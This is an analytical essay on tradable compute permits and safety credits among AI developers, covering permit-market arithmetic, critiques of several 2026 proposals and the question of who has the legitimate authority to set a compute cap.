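# Tradable Compute Quotas and Safety Credits Between AI Developers: When Would They Be Legitimate?

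## What would be traded and how a permit market works

Tradable compute quotas are a proposed way of regulating artificial intelligence. A public authority would limit the total computing work that AI companies may do for some purpose, divide that total into permits, and let the companies trade them. This computing work, called compute, goes into training or running AI systems and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. The rules would mostly affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Under a related proposal, a developer that does more testing or safety research than the rules require would earn safety credits, which another developer could buy to meet part of its own obligation.

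Both ideas come from environmental policy. The European Union, China, California and South Korea run markets in emission allowances. No tradable scheme of either kind appears to be in force for AI. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) wrote that market-based methods were missing from both the debate and the research on AI governance, and offered their own design as a call to action.

Such a market could save money and still lack legitimacy. A rule or institution is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen differently. The four most important conditions for legitimacy here are that a proper authority sets the limit, the first allocation is fair, outsiders can verify compliance, and a core set of duties cannot be traded.

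### Cap, quota and permit

The cap is the total amount of the regulated activity that all participants together may carry out in a period. A compute quota is one developer's share of the cap. A permit is a transferable unit of quota, usually called an "allowance" in emissions trading.

A period runs like this. The authority fixes the cap and gives out or sells permits that add up to it. Developers then train and run their models, and trade permits as they find they need more or fewer. When the period closes, the authority compares each developer's measured use with the permits it holds and penalises any shortfall. Companies may trade allowances, as Bornstein and Bedi stress, but they can never create new ones, and the cap depends on that rule. If developer $i$ starts with $q_i$ permits and buys a net $x_i$ (negative for a seller), its use $u_i$ must satisfy

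$$u_i \le q_i + x_i.$$

Every purchase is someone else's sale, so the $x_i$ sum to zero. Trade can therefore move compute between developers without raising their total use above the sum of the $q_i$, which is the cap, provided that use is measured honestly and the penalty costs more than a permit.

The regulated purpose under a cap could be training, the everyday running of finished models (inference), or both. Bornstein and Bedi put the training of a state-of-the-art language model at close to $10^{27}$ operations. For inference, they assumed a model with half a trillion parameters, which needs about $8 \times 10^{14}$ operations for an average query, and 2.5 billion prompts a day at OpenAI. That comes to about $7 \times 10^{26}$ operations a year, the same order of magnitude as the training run. These are rough estimates, but if they are anywhere near right, a cap on training alone would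 miss a very large part of a big developer's computation.

Compute is the usual candidate for the traded unit because outsiders may be able to measure it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument: large-scale computing is detectable, its owners can control who uses it, it can be measured, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in chipmaking. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, so a quota on them would be much harder to enforce.

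### Two developers and 120 permits

Suppose developers A and B each use 100 units of compute. The authority caps total use at 120 units and gives each developer 60 permits, so both must cut back. The cost of giving up one unit is 1 for A and 3 for B, perhaps because A can get similar results from more efficient software.

If the authority forbids trade, each developer gives up 40 units. A loses 40 and B loses 120, for a total of 160. If the authority allows trade, A can sell 40 permits to B. A then gives up 80 units and loses 80, and B gives up no units.

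| | No trade | A sells 40 permits |
|---|---|---|
| Units A uses | 60 | 20 |
| Units B uses | 60 | 100 |
| Total use | 120 | 120 |
| Cost to A of cutting back | 40 | 80 |
| Cost to B of cutting back | 120 | 0 |
| Total cost | 160 | 80 |

Trading halves the total cost without changing total use. The payment for the permits is not part of that total because it passes from one developer to the other, but it determines how they split the saving. Any price between 1 and 3 leaves both better off than under the no-trade rule. At a price of 2, B pays A 80, and each gains 40. With only two traders, the price depends on bargaining. If there were many sellers in A's position, competition would push the price towards 1, and buyers would keep nearly all of the saving.

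Bornstein and Bedi list a tax on compute among the alternatives. If the authority charged 2 per unit, A would give up all 100 of its units, since losing each one costs it only 1, and total use would fall to 100. If the charge were one half, neither developer would cut anything and the total would stay at 200. To reach 120 with a tax, the authority would have to know the developers' costs, which they have every reason to misreport. With permits it would not need to know those costs, but it would not control the price, which could turn out far higher or lower than anyone planned for.

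The trade also concentrates the permits. B held half of the 120 permits before it and holds 100, or 83 per cent, afterwards. Each permit that A sells to B saves 2 and raises B's share. If the authority barred any developer from holding more than 80 permits, A could sell only 20, the total cost would be 120, and half of the saving would be lost.

This would hardly matter for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does the same harm to the climate whichever firm emits it. Compute may well be different. Sastry and colleagues note that the general performance of large models improves predictably as developers apply more compute, so one run of 100 units may yield a more capable and more dangerous system than two runs of 60. B used 100 units before the cap and still uses 100 after the trade. The cap still works if the worry is total energy use or the overall pace of the industry, but if the worry is the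 largest single training run, the trade has completely undone the restriction for the developer that most wanted to escape it.

Concentration also raises a question of power. Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for state-of-the-art AI as an oligopoly and ask what happens if the aims of a few companies diverge from those of the public. Sastry and colleagues list concentration of power among the risks of any compute governance. A permit market could concentrate power further, although A would at least be paid, and Bornstein and Bedi count payments to smaller and more efficient companies among the benefits they hope for.

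The example doesn't show whether 120 was the right cap. Its costs are private costs, meaning the profits or research that each developer forgoes. B's figure of 3 may reflect a valuable medical product or a strong position in advertising. A permit market allocates compute to the developers who will pay most for it, and they may not be the ones who would do the most good with it.

### Credits and baselines

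A credit scheme starts from a baseline, the level of activity above or below which a participant earns credits. Bornstein and Bedi class both cap-and-trade and credit programmes as tradable permit systems, and the trading looks much the same in each. But a cap-and-trade authority fixes total activity in advance, whereas the total under a credit scheme depends on what participants do relative to their baselines.

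If the same two developers instead faced a standard rate of 0.6 units of compute per unit of output, a developer that used less than the standard would earn credits, and one that used more would have to buy them. If A and B each produce 100 units of output, the rule allows 120 units of compute, the same as the cap did. If both double their output, it allows 240, so total compute use can double while both developers comply and the credits balance. Under cap-and-trade, the number of permits would have stayed at 120 and their price would have risen.

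Some programs called cap-and-trade also lack a fixed total. Bornstein and Bedi describe benchmarking, a common way of giving out free allowances in which a company's allocation depends on its current output and an efficiency standard. Unless the authority also caps the sum of these allocations, the total will rise and fall with output, as it does under a credit scheme.

For safety credits, the baseline is a floor. Suppose each developer must commission 1,000 hours of outside testing a year. Developer A commissions 1,400 hours and sells 400 hours of credit to developer B, which then commissions only 600. Together they have commissioned 2,000 hours, as the rule intended. But if A had always planned to commission 1,400 hours, the total without the sale would have been 2,400, because B would have had to commission its full 1,000. The sale would then have reduced testing by 400 hours, and B would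 have paid for work that was going to happen anyway. To prevent this, credits must satisfy additionality, which means that the credited work would not have been done without the payment. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what a company would have done otherwise. A permit market avoids this problem because the authority only has to measure how much compute developers actually used.

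The word "credit" can be confusing here because it also refers to tax credits. A tax credit for efficient data centres, which Bornstein and Bedi class with subsidies, is money from the government and does not discharge anyone else's obligation.

### Chips, futures and private regulators

A developer that buys chips or rents time in a cloud data centre gets the ability to compute. A permit is permission to use that ability for the regulated purpose, and under a cap a developer needs both. In the example, A and B own enough hardware for 200 units and hold permits for 120. The other 80 units of capacity must stand idle or be used for something the cap doesn't cover. Manufacturers can make more chips when the price rises, but only the authority can issue more permits. A binding cap would therefore probably shift value from the hardware to the permits, because chip time without a permit would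 be worth less than it is now.

Compute futures are a different product, and the similar names will cause confusion. A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. CME Group (2026), the American exchange operator, announced in August that it would launch two such contracts on 5 October, tied to the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, so that businesses could manage what they pay for compute. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and settles financially. Suppose a developer buys a contract at $3.00 an hour and the rental index stands at $3.50 when the contract expires. The developer receives 50 cents times 730, or $365. The contract gives it no chip time or permission to do anything, and does not limit how much compute anyone uses. A developer facing a cap could not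 rely on the contract as insurance against expensive permits, since the cap might push rental prices down while pushing permit prices up.

The contracts have been delayed. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, opened a consultation in August, and Srinivasan (2026), in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, counted more than 100 responses by late October. Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026) reports that CME missed its launch date after the CFTC extended its review to 9 November. In November, the Financial Times reported that the CFTC was adding at least 60 more days, according to *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Trading would then start in early 2027 at the soonest. The CFTC had not announced that decision and declined to comment on it. The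 same report said that the exchange group ICE and the prediction-market company Kalshi were planning similar products, but Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reported a complaint that Kalshi already offered one.

The CFTC's reasons for caution about compute derivatives are also relevant to permits. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) takes the preliminary view that compute is mostly sold in private deals at prices outsiders cannot see, that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate the market, and that compute may not yet be standardised enough to trade like an ordinary commodity. An authority issuing permits could define a standard unit itself, but it could not create a large number of independent traders, and a permit market confined to frontier developers would have very few.

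A "regulatory market," as proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), is a system in which companies must buy oversight from private regulators that compete for clients. It involves neither compute nor permits. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, first circulated the proposal in December 2019. Under the proposal, the government would choose an outcome, such as a reasonably low accident rate among self-driving vehicles or no unjustified discrimination in hiring. It would license private regulators that can show they achieve that outcome, and continue to audit them. In one of the paper's examples, a private regulator for banks might build machine-learning tools and require its clients to let those tools sample and audit their transactions automatically.

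Hadfield and Clark propose that government keep choosing the goals of regulation while competing firms choose the methods. They argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough, and that when legislatures leave this job to industry standards bodies, private parties make value judgements that belong to the public. Under cap-and-trade, government similarly sets the limit and firms decide how to meet it.

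A company that hires a private regulator, however, pays to have its own conduct supervised, and its obligations stay the same. Buying permits loosens the buyer's obligations. A developer that buys 40 permits may do 40 more units of the restricted activity because another developer has agreed to do 40 fewer. A government could use both systems, with licensed private regulators auditing compute use or certifying safety credits. It would then have to watch for regulators that win clients by being lenient, which is why Hadfield and Clark propose that the government audit regulators as well as license them.

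## Proposals for tradable compute permits in AI

Writers on AI sometimes mention a market in compute permits, but detailed designs are scarce. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the risks of language models, briefly mentions cap-and-trade for FLOPs before discussing the registration and licensing of large training runs. Weisbach (2023), in *Regulatory Trading*, observed that regulators outside environmental and natural-resources law use trading only in isolated cases, such as taxi licences and airport landing slots, and that governments had adopted few if any of the proposals to extend it.

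Three proposals from 2026 go further, with different aims. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February, aims to get developers to invest more in safety. Bornstein and Bedi want to cut the energy AI uses and help academics and smaller companies compete. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July scenario subtitled "Plan A", would slow the growth of AI and robotics and pay the proceeds to citizens. For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a November proposal by Larsen and Dean (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, has a cap but no trading.

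| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | AI Futures Project | Larsen and Dean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safer training | Less energy use, easier access | Slower growth, shared gains | Slower AI research |
| Regulated activity | High-stakes training runs | Inference for customers | Building chips and robots | Research that makes AI more capable |
| Unit | Compute, scaled by risk | Power used for computing | Robots and new compute | Share of a company's compute |
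| Cap | Fixed total, no figure given | Depends on companies' own use | Production grows at most fourfold a year | 15% in the main estimate |
| Allocation | Auction | Free, by formula | Auction | Same percentage for every company |
| Trade | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enforcement | Random audits, rising penalties | Penalties and taxes | Monitored zones and data centres | Audited disclosures |

### Permits scaled by risk

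Christoph bases his proposal on compute because cloud providers already log and bill it by the GPU-hour, whereas judging what a model can do involves opinion. A regulator would define high-stakes training runs using compute thresholds and related signs of capability, and only those runs would fall under the cap and need permits. Enforcement would rely on random audits and escalating penalties rather than real-time monitoring of every run. The auction revenue could pay for auditors, testing facilities and safety work in countries that lack them.

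The unusual part is a risk multiplier. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the danger of misuse, and their findings would scale the number of permits it needs. Christoph gives no numbers, but the arithmetic is simple. A developer with multiplier $m$ that uses $u$ units of compute needs $m \times u$ permits, so 100 permits cover

$$u = \frac{100}{m}.$$

At a multiplier of 0.5, 100 permits cover 200 units of compute. At a multiplier of 2, they cover 50.

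This gives developers a financial reason to be safer. Suppose permits cost \$1 million each and a developer plans to use 100 units. If better safeguards bring its multiplier down from 1 to 0.8, it needs 20 fewer permits and saves \$20 million, whereas under an ordinary cap it would save nothing. It should be willing to spend up to \$20 million on the safeguards.

The drawback of this incentive is that the authority no longer controls total compute. With 1,000 permits in circulation, developers can use 500 units of compute if the evaluators rate all of them at 2, and 2,000 units if the evaluators rate all of them at 0.5. Trading can also change the total. When a developer rated at 2 sells 100 permits to one rated at 0.5, the seller gives up 50 units and the buyer gains 200, so the total allowed rises by 150.

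Christoph might well be happy with that trade, because it moves compute to the safer developer. But total risk stays the same only if the ratings are right. Suppose the buyer's multiplier should have been 1. The seller's cut removed 100 units of risk (50 units of compute times 2), and the buyer's expansion added 200 (200 units times 1). The trade therefore raised total risk by 100 units, although both companies complied and the number of permits stayed the same.

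Evaluators would come under heavy pressure from developers, because a multiplier of 0.8 would save a developer \$20 million whether or not the developer had earned it. Multipliers could also drift downward. If the industry average fell from 1 to 0.8, the same permits would allow 25 per cent more compute. The authority could offset this by issuing fewer permits, but each developer would still gain from having a lower multiplier than its rivals.

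The multiplier also does not stop a developer with a good rating from buying enough permits for one enormous run. Christoph's article has no separate limit on the size of a single run, and the scheme would probably need one.

Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and he sees permits as one layer alongside evaluations, incident reporting and rules for particular applications. He also expects problems with deciding which runs count as high-stakes, with developers who split large jobs to stay below the threshold, and with monitoring that could turn into government surveillance. He answers that bank regulators already cope with similar problems when they require more capital against riskier assets, and that imperfect pricing is better than none. This argument holds only if the ratings track real risk reasonably well. Otherwise, the multiplier gives more compute to the developers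 best at getting low ratings.

### Free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi worry about energy and access. They estimate that answering OpenAI's queries uses about 850,000 kilowatt-hours and emits about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day. They fear that a cap on all computation would damage research, so they would limit only the power that companies use to run models for consumers. A company would need no allowances to train a model of any size or to run models internally for its own research. The scheme therefore does very little for safety, though safety isn't its main purpose.

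Companies above a set level of FLOP use would have to take part. They would receive allowances free, because Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay, a problem they call "AI leakage". Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, and any company that exceeded its holding would face harsh penalties. The number of allowances that company $i$ receives is

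$$A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i.$$

Here $O_i$ is the company's output, which Bornstein and Bedi measure as the FLOPs it uses. The benchmark $B$ is a standard amount of energy per FLOP. They give it in watts per FLOP, but watts measure power, so the consistent unit would be joules per FLOP. The assistance factor $C_i$ is normally 1. The authority could, for example, raise it for a company that runs on hydropower or lower it for one that broke the rules the year before. If the company uses $E_i$ of energy per FLOP, its allowances cover $F_i = A_i / E_i$ FLOPs.

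Suppose two companies each use 100 units of compute, and $B$ and $C$ are both 1, so each gets 100 allowances. The efficient company needs 0.8 allowances per unit and has 20 to spare. The inefficient one needs 1.2 per unit and is 20 short. If the efficient company sells its spare allowances to the inefficient one, both use as much compute and energy as before, and only money has changed hands. To force a reduction, the authority has to tighten the benchmark. At $B = 0.9$, each company gets 90 allowances, and together they are 20 short of the 200 they need.

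The payments may not reach the people Bornstein and Bedi most want to help. Only companies inside the scheme receive allowances, so a university laboratory or start-up below the threshold would have nothing to sell. A lower threshold would bring them in but also subject them to compliance costs, which Bornstein and Bedi describe as a barrier for small companies.

### The two theorems

Bornstein and Bedi support their design with a model of a single company. It chooses how many FLOPs, $x$, to use in a year. More compute gives better performance with diminishing returns, and each FLOP costs $a$ in electricity, cooling and infrastructure. The company maximises

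$$u(x) = -x^{-k} - ax,$$

where $x^{-k}$ stands for the model's error and $k > 0$ governs how quickly the error falls. At the best choice, the benefit of one more FLOP equals its cost, so $kx^{-(k+1)} = a$. This gives their first theorem, for a company without regulation:

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}.$$

For the second theorem they add a permit market. The company has allowances for $F$ FLOPs and sells $y$ of them at price $b$, with a negative $y$ meaning that it buys. It now maximises $-x^{-k} - ax + by$, subject to $x + y \le F$. Leaving allowances unused would waste money, so $y = F - x$, and the company's objective becomes

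$$-x^{-k} - (a+b)x + bF.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $x$. In effect the price of a FLOP has risen from $a$ to $a + b$, because each FLOP that the company uses is one it can't sell. The second theorem follows:

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}, \qquad y^* = F - x^*.$$

With $k = 1$ and $a = b = 0.01$, use falls from 10 to 7.07 (in arbitrary units), a reduction of 29 per cent. For any positive $b$, the second expression is smaller than the first, which is why Bornstein and Bedi say their system "provably" reduces computation.

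The algebra is right, but the result assumes that permits have a positive price and that a company's allocation doesn't change when its compute use does.

### Where the permit price comes from

The allowance $F$ does not appear in the second theorem's expression for compute use, so a company with allowances for 5 units and one with allowances for 500 would both use 7.07 units. This can be true of one small company facing a given price, but not of a whole market.

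Suppose every company is identical and has allowances for 10 units. At a price of 0.01, each wants to use 7.07 units and sell the remaining 2.93, and nobody wants to buy. The price falls to zero and they all go back to using 10. In a market of identical companies, the price must settle where each one uses exactly what it holds, which means

$$b = \frac{k}{F^{k+1}} - a.$$

In the example, the price is 0.01 at an allocation of 7.07, about 0.0023 at an allocation of 9, and zero at an allocation of 10 or more. So the authority causes the reduction by issuing too few allowances to meet demand, and the theorem assumes this scarcity when it assumes a positive price.

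Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company can end up better off under the scheme if its allowance is large enough, which in the example means $F$ above about 8.28. Some efficient companies could be in that position, but not all companies could, because every sale needs a buyer. Across all companies, the payments cancel out, leaving the private cost of using less compute than they would have chosen.

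### When the allocation follows use

The allocation formula creates a bigger problem. The second theorem holds $F$ fixed while the company decides how much to compute. But $O$ in the formula is the company's own compute use, so a company that uses more gets more allowances. Bornstein and Bedi's analysis leaves this out. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, corrects the omission.

Let the allowance be a fraction $\alpha$ of current use, so that $F = \alpha x$. From the allocation formula, $\alpha = B \times C / E$. The company must buy allowances for the remaining $(1-\alpha)x$, and it maximises

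$$-x^{-k} - ax - b(1-\alpha)x.$$

Its best choice is then

$$x^* = \left(\frac{k}{a + b(1-\alpha)}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}.$$

The company no longer faces the full permit price on each extra FLOP, because part of the price comes back to it as free allowances. With the same values of $k$, $a$ and $b$ as before:

| Allowance as a fraction of current use ($\alpha$) | Compute used | Change from 10 |
|---|---|---|
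| 0 | 7.07 | −29% |
| 0.5 | 8.16 | −18% |
| 0.9 | 9.53 | −5% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.54 | +5% |

Most of the reduction disappears at $\alpha = 0.9$, and all of it at $\alpha = 1$. A company that beats the benchmark has an $\alpha$ above 1 and uses more compute than it would with no scheme, because it receives more allowances for each extra FLOP than that FLOP requires. The scheme may still save energy if work moves from wasteful companies to efficient ones, but this increase contradicts the claim that every company uses fewer FLOPs.

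The authority would probably base the allocation on past use. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European Union's two-year rolling average as a model, but averaging delays the effect without removing it. An extra FLOP this year costs the company $b$ now and earns it allowances worth $\alpha b/2$ in each of the next two years. If the company discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, those allowances are worth about 87 per cent of what they would be worth if received today. At $\alpha = 1$ its steady use would be 9.40, a reduction of 6 per cent instead of 29. A large company that plans several years ahead would easily notice this incentive.

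Measuring output in FLOPs also gives developers little reward for needing fewer FLOPs per answer, the kind of efficiency that Bornstein and Bedi most admire. Their main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that cut computing costs with leaner model designs. If a company learns to answer the same questions with half the FLOPs, its measured output halves, and so do its future allowances. The benchmark does reward using less energy per FLOP, which comes from better chips and cooling.

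One remedy would be to count answers as output, but the authority would then have to define a standard answer, when answers range from a one-line reply to an hour of machine reasoning. Another would be grandfathering, which gives each company an allowance equal to a fraction of the compute it used in a past base period. Nothing the company did now would change that allowance, and the second theorem would apply as long as the authority made allowances scarce. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, partly because of evidence that grandfathering does less to encourage investment in efficient technology. Grandfathering would also favour companies that were already large, which raises a question of fairness.

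### Plan A: permits to build

Plan A describes a much larger change, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported Plan A's release on 9 July and listed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, among its six authors.

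*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a description of tradable permits to build robots or compute. Under this scheme, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and cap the total production of robots and compute. Governments auction the permits, companies may trade them freely, and the state pays the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

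*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a limit of fourfold annual growth in production, and an American cap in 2032 of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. A robot permit costs about \$200,000. If the government sold all 80 million, it would raise \$16 trillion, or roughly \$47,000 for each American, which is consistent with the \$45,000 dividend that the review mentions for 2032. The blogger Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for Plan A, gives a lower figure of \$25,000 a year, starting in 2033, in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

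A limit of fourfold annual growth is very loose by normal standards, since it allows production to rise 64-fold in three years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say the aim is to hold economic growth to one doubling a year. Alexander explains that the two governments would want some limit because China would otherwise have good reason to fear falling behind. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, America's would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years.

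Plan A's main safety rule is a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, which is separate from the permits. As Alexander describes it, the two governments set the ceiling, raise it together, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. A company that buys more permits can build more data centres and run more copies of its systems, but it can't train a system above the ceiling. This largely avoids the problem that the richest developer in a compute market could buy enough permits for the most dangerous training run. But governments must then be able to measure capability, which is the kind of judgement that Christoph hoped to avoid by counting compute.

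Enforcement depends on the two countries jointly controlling the supply of chips and inspecting each other's data centres. Consumer hardware would mostly escape these controls. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Plan A has a fallback if consumer hardware production heads towards about twice its current level. Governments could then introduce cap-and-trade for ordinary consumer chips, require a redesign that makes such chips useless for training AI, or do both and leave the redesigned chips uncapped.

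### A capital tax and a basic income

Growiec and colleagues compare Plan A's permits with other ways of spreading the gains from AI. They conclude that the permits are equivalent to a tax on capital (here, compute and robots) combined with a universal basic income that rises and falls with permit revenue. A company pays the state for each robot or chip it adds, and the state divides the money equally among everyone. The companies and their shareholders still own the machines.

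In their model, once machines can do all essential work, almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital. If the state takes a fraction $\tau$ of that income and returns it in equal payments, the variance of incomes falls in proportion to $(1-\tau)^2$, so taking half would leave a quarter of the original variance. Ownership stays as unequal as before, which is one reason Growiec and colleagues see more promise in giving people shares in the capital itself. But they see a practical advantage in permits over an ordinary tax, because companies must pay before they build, which makes evasion harder, especially inside closely monitored zones.

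The equivalence holds only if the state sells the permits. If it gave them away, the companies that received them would keep their scarcity value, and there would be no dividend to pay. The equivalence also covers only who gets the income, not how many machines companies build. A tax could raise the same revenue, but the number of chips and robots would depend on how companies reacted to it, whereas Plan A proposes to limit that number directly.

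### Objections to Plan A

The LessWrong reviewer is broadly favourable but expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. There is no obvious way to divide the total between the United States and China, because a per-capita limit would reduce China's lead in robots and the United States would object to a limit based on how many robots each country had when it signed. The two sides would also argue over what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and returning to them a year or two later. Trading wouldn't settle this dispute, because somebody must first decide who holds or sells the initial permits.

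Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises a more serious objection, which is that the permits let the world's stock of compute keep growing while the agreement holds back AI capabilities. If the agreement then collapses, countries can race to superintelligence with far more hardware than they had at the start. Kokotajlo acknowledged this danger in his interview with Rodriguez. He said that the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute, and that Plan A would therefore have the newer data centres destroyed if the deal failed. Forethought doubts this would work in time, because detecting a violation might take days, and by then the country that broke the deal might have finished its leap in capability or copied its models elsewhere.

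The LessWrong reviewer replies that speed is only one source of danger, and that researchers would know more about controlling AI by the time a late race began. Both points seem right to me, and together they suggest that the growth limit matters more than whether companies can trade under it. A stricter limit would leave less hardware for a race, but it would also mean less growth. If fewer permits brought in less money, it would also shrink the dividend, which helps make the deal politically bearable. Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

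### A cap that companies can't trade

Larsen and Dean have a more immediate aim, which is to delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and progress rapidly compounds. They would limit the share of its own compute that each company may use for capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable. The rest could go to serving customers, safety research or other permitted uses. Companies would publish a verified compute allocation disclosure, an audited report of how they divide their compute.

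In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under a 15 per cent cap, it would have to cut its research compute by about three quarters. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put something more durable in place, such as Plan A. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

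A cap on the share of compute used for research delays a company only for a limited time. Suppose the company has 100 units of compute and the cap cuts its research compute from 64 units to 15. When its total compute reaches 427 units, 15 per cent of it is 64 again. This takes just over a year if its compute doubles every six months, the rate that Growiec and colleagues cite for frontier AI as a whole. The company's research compute would then stay about a year behind where it would have been without the cap. This agrees only loosely with Larsen and Dean's estimate, because the 64 per cent is illustrative and research depends on more than compute.

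Others have proposed similar limits. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a June post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends layered restrictions on internal research compute, starting with a hard cap on the total. The post also describes significant drawbacks of taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested minimum allocations of compute that the government would adjust as it measured AI capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would build compute ceilings and licences into chips. A traded quota could in principle use the same hardware if the authority updated the licences after each sale.

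Making Larsen and Dean's cap tradable would probably defeat its purpose. As in the example of the 120 permits, trade would keep the total the same but concentrate the permits with the buyer willing to pay the most. That would probably be the leading developer, which is also the one most likely to set off an intelligence explosion.

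## Who may set the cap

In the two-developer example, trade halved the cost of meeting a cap of 120 units, and it would have done so whether a legislature, a general or the developers themselves had set the cap. That saving is a matter of efficiency, whether the cap's burdens fall where they should is a matter of justice, and legitimacy concerns the standing of whoever set the cap. A developer that thinks 150 units would have been wiser and fairer may still have reason to accept 120 from a legitimate authority, much as people who voted against a tax have reason to pay it. But nobody would have a duty to obey a hacker who broke into every data centre and enforced the ideal cap.

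Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, described two sources of legitimacy in *Governing in Europe* (1999). A decision has input legitimacy when it reflects what the people it binds have chosen, and output legitimacy when it solves problems they share. Scharpf thought the European Union had to rely mostly on output legitimacy, because its citizens lacked the common identity that makes people accept losing a vote. A compute cap designed by experts would also rely mostly on output legitimacy, which would be hard to demonstrate because the cap's main result would be the absence of a disaster.

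Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, proposed a fuller test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They treat legitimacy as a right to rule. A legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and people have a reason to comply even with rules they dislike. They require less than full justice, because people disagree about justice and often need a common rule before they can settle the disagreement. They say a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must also avoid serious injustice, provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and broadly do what it claims to do. Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge whether it meets these conditions, and to contest its terms, including who is accountable to whom.

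Buchanan and Keohane had bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind, so their test fits a treaty better than a deal between companies. It still shows that a cap agreed between developers would lack democratic consent and an obvious way for outsiders to contest it, even if the cap did no injustice and brought real benefits.

### The argument from answerability

The case against letting developers set the cap can be put as a short argument:

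1. A permit licenses a developer to impose risk on other people.
2. Such a licence must come from an authority that is answerable to the people at risk.
3. An agreement among developers is not answerable to those people.
4. So an agreement among developers cannot issue the licence.

A developer could argue that permits don't give anyone permission to do anything, since it needed nobody's permission to train a model before the cap. If A and B agree to use less compute, they reduce the risk to everyone else. They don't give each other permission to train models, just as two motorists who agree to drive more slowly don't give each other permission to drive.

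This is right about restraint, but a permit also grants an entitlement. A developer with 100 permits can claim that it is allowed to use 100 units of compute, and it can sell that entitlement to another developer. The market depends on this, because nobody would pay for a permit that didn't entitle them to anything. The argument therefore applies to developers who issue permits, but leaves them free to restrain themselves.

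An authority is answerable when the people at risk, or representatives they can remove, can demand reasons for the risk and change the rule. Answerability cannot require the consent of each person at risk. Governments license drivers, chemical plants and airlines without asking everyone who lives beside a road or under a flight path, and almost no such activity would be lawful if all of them had to consent.

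The mandate needed to set a cap also depends on the size of the risk it permits. According to the AI Futures Project, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure condition to one in a billion per flight hour. To illustrate how a government might regulate AI companies, the Project suggests limiting each company's existential risk to roughly 1 per cent a month, a figure it calls enormously high. If three companies each ran that risk independently for a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 30 per cent. Permitting that much risk requires a much stronger mandate than issuing a driving licence does, because no court or election could put things right after the worst outcome.

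Emergencies pose a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose a dangerous training run is weeks away, no government can act in time, and the leading developers can stop it by agreeing to a cap. Telling them to wait for a vote would be perverse. On Scharpf's account, good results could justify their agreement.

But an emergency that justifies stopping the run doesn't justify creating a permit market. A passenger is right to grab the wheel of a runaway bus, but that doesn't give them the right to run the bus company or sell seats. The developers could stop the run and then ask a public authority to confirm, change or end the restriction. Someone independent also needs to judge the results, because the developers have a large financial interest in what the right cap is. If no catastrophe follows a cap of 120, the right number could still have been 60 or 200.

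Customers can leave, employees can resign, and courts can award damages, so developers might also say that they already answer to the public. Some developers have also invited outside scrutiny. Anthropic, for example, has committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its systems, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes. These checks are worth having, but most people at risk are neither customers nor employees, damages come too late for an irreversible harm, and an evaluator who thinks the cap is too high can report that but cannot lower it.

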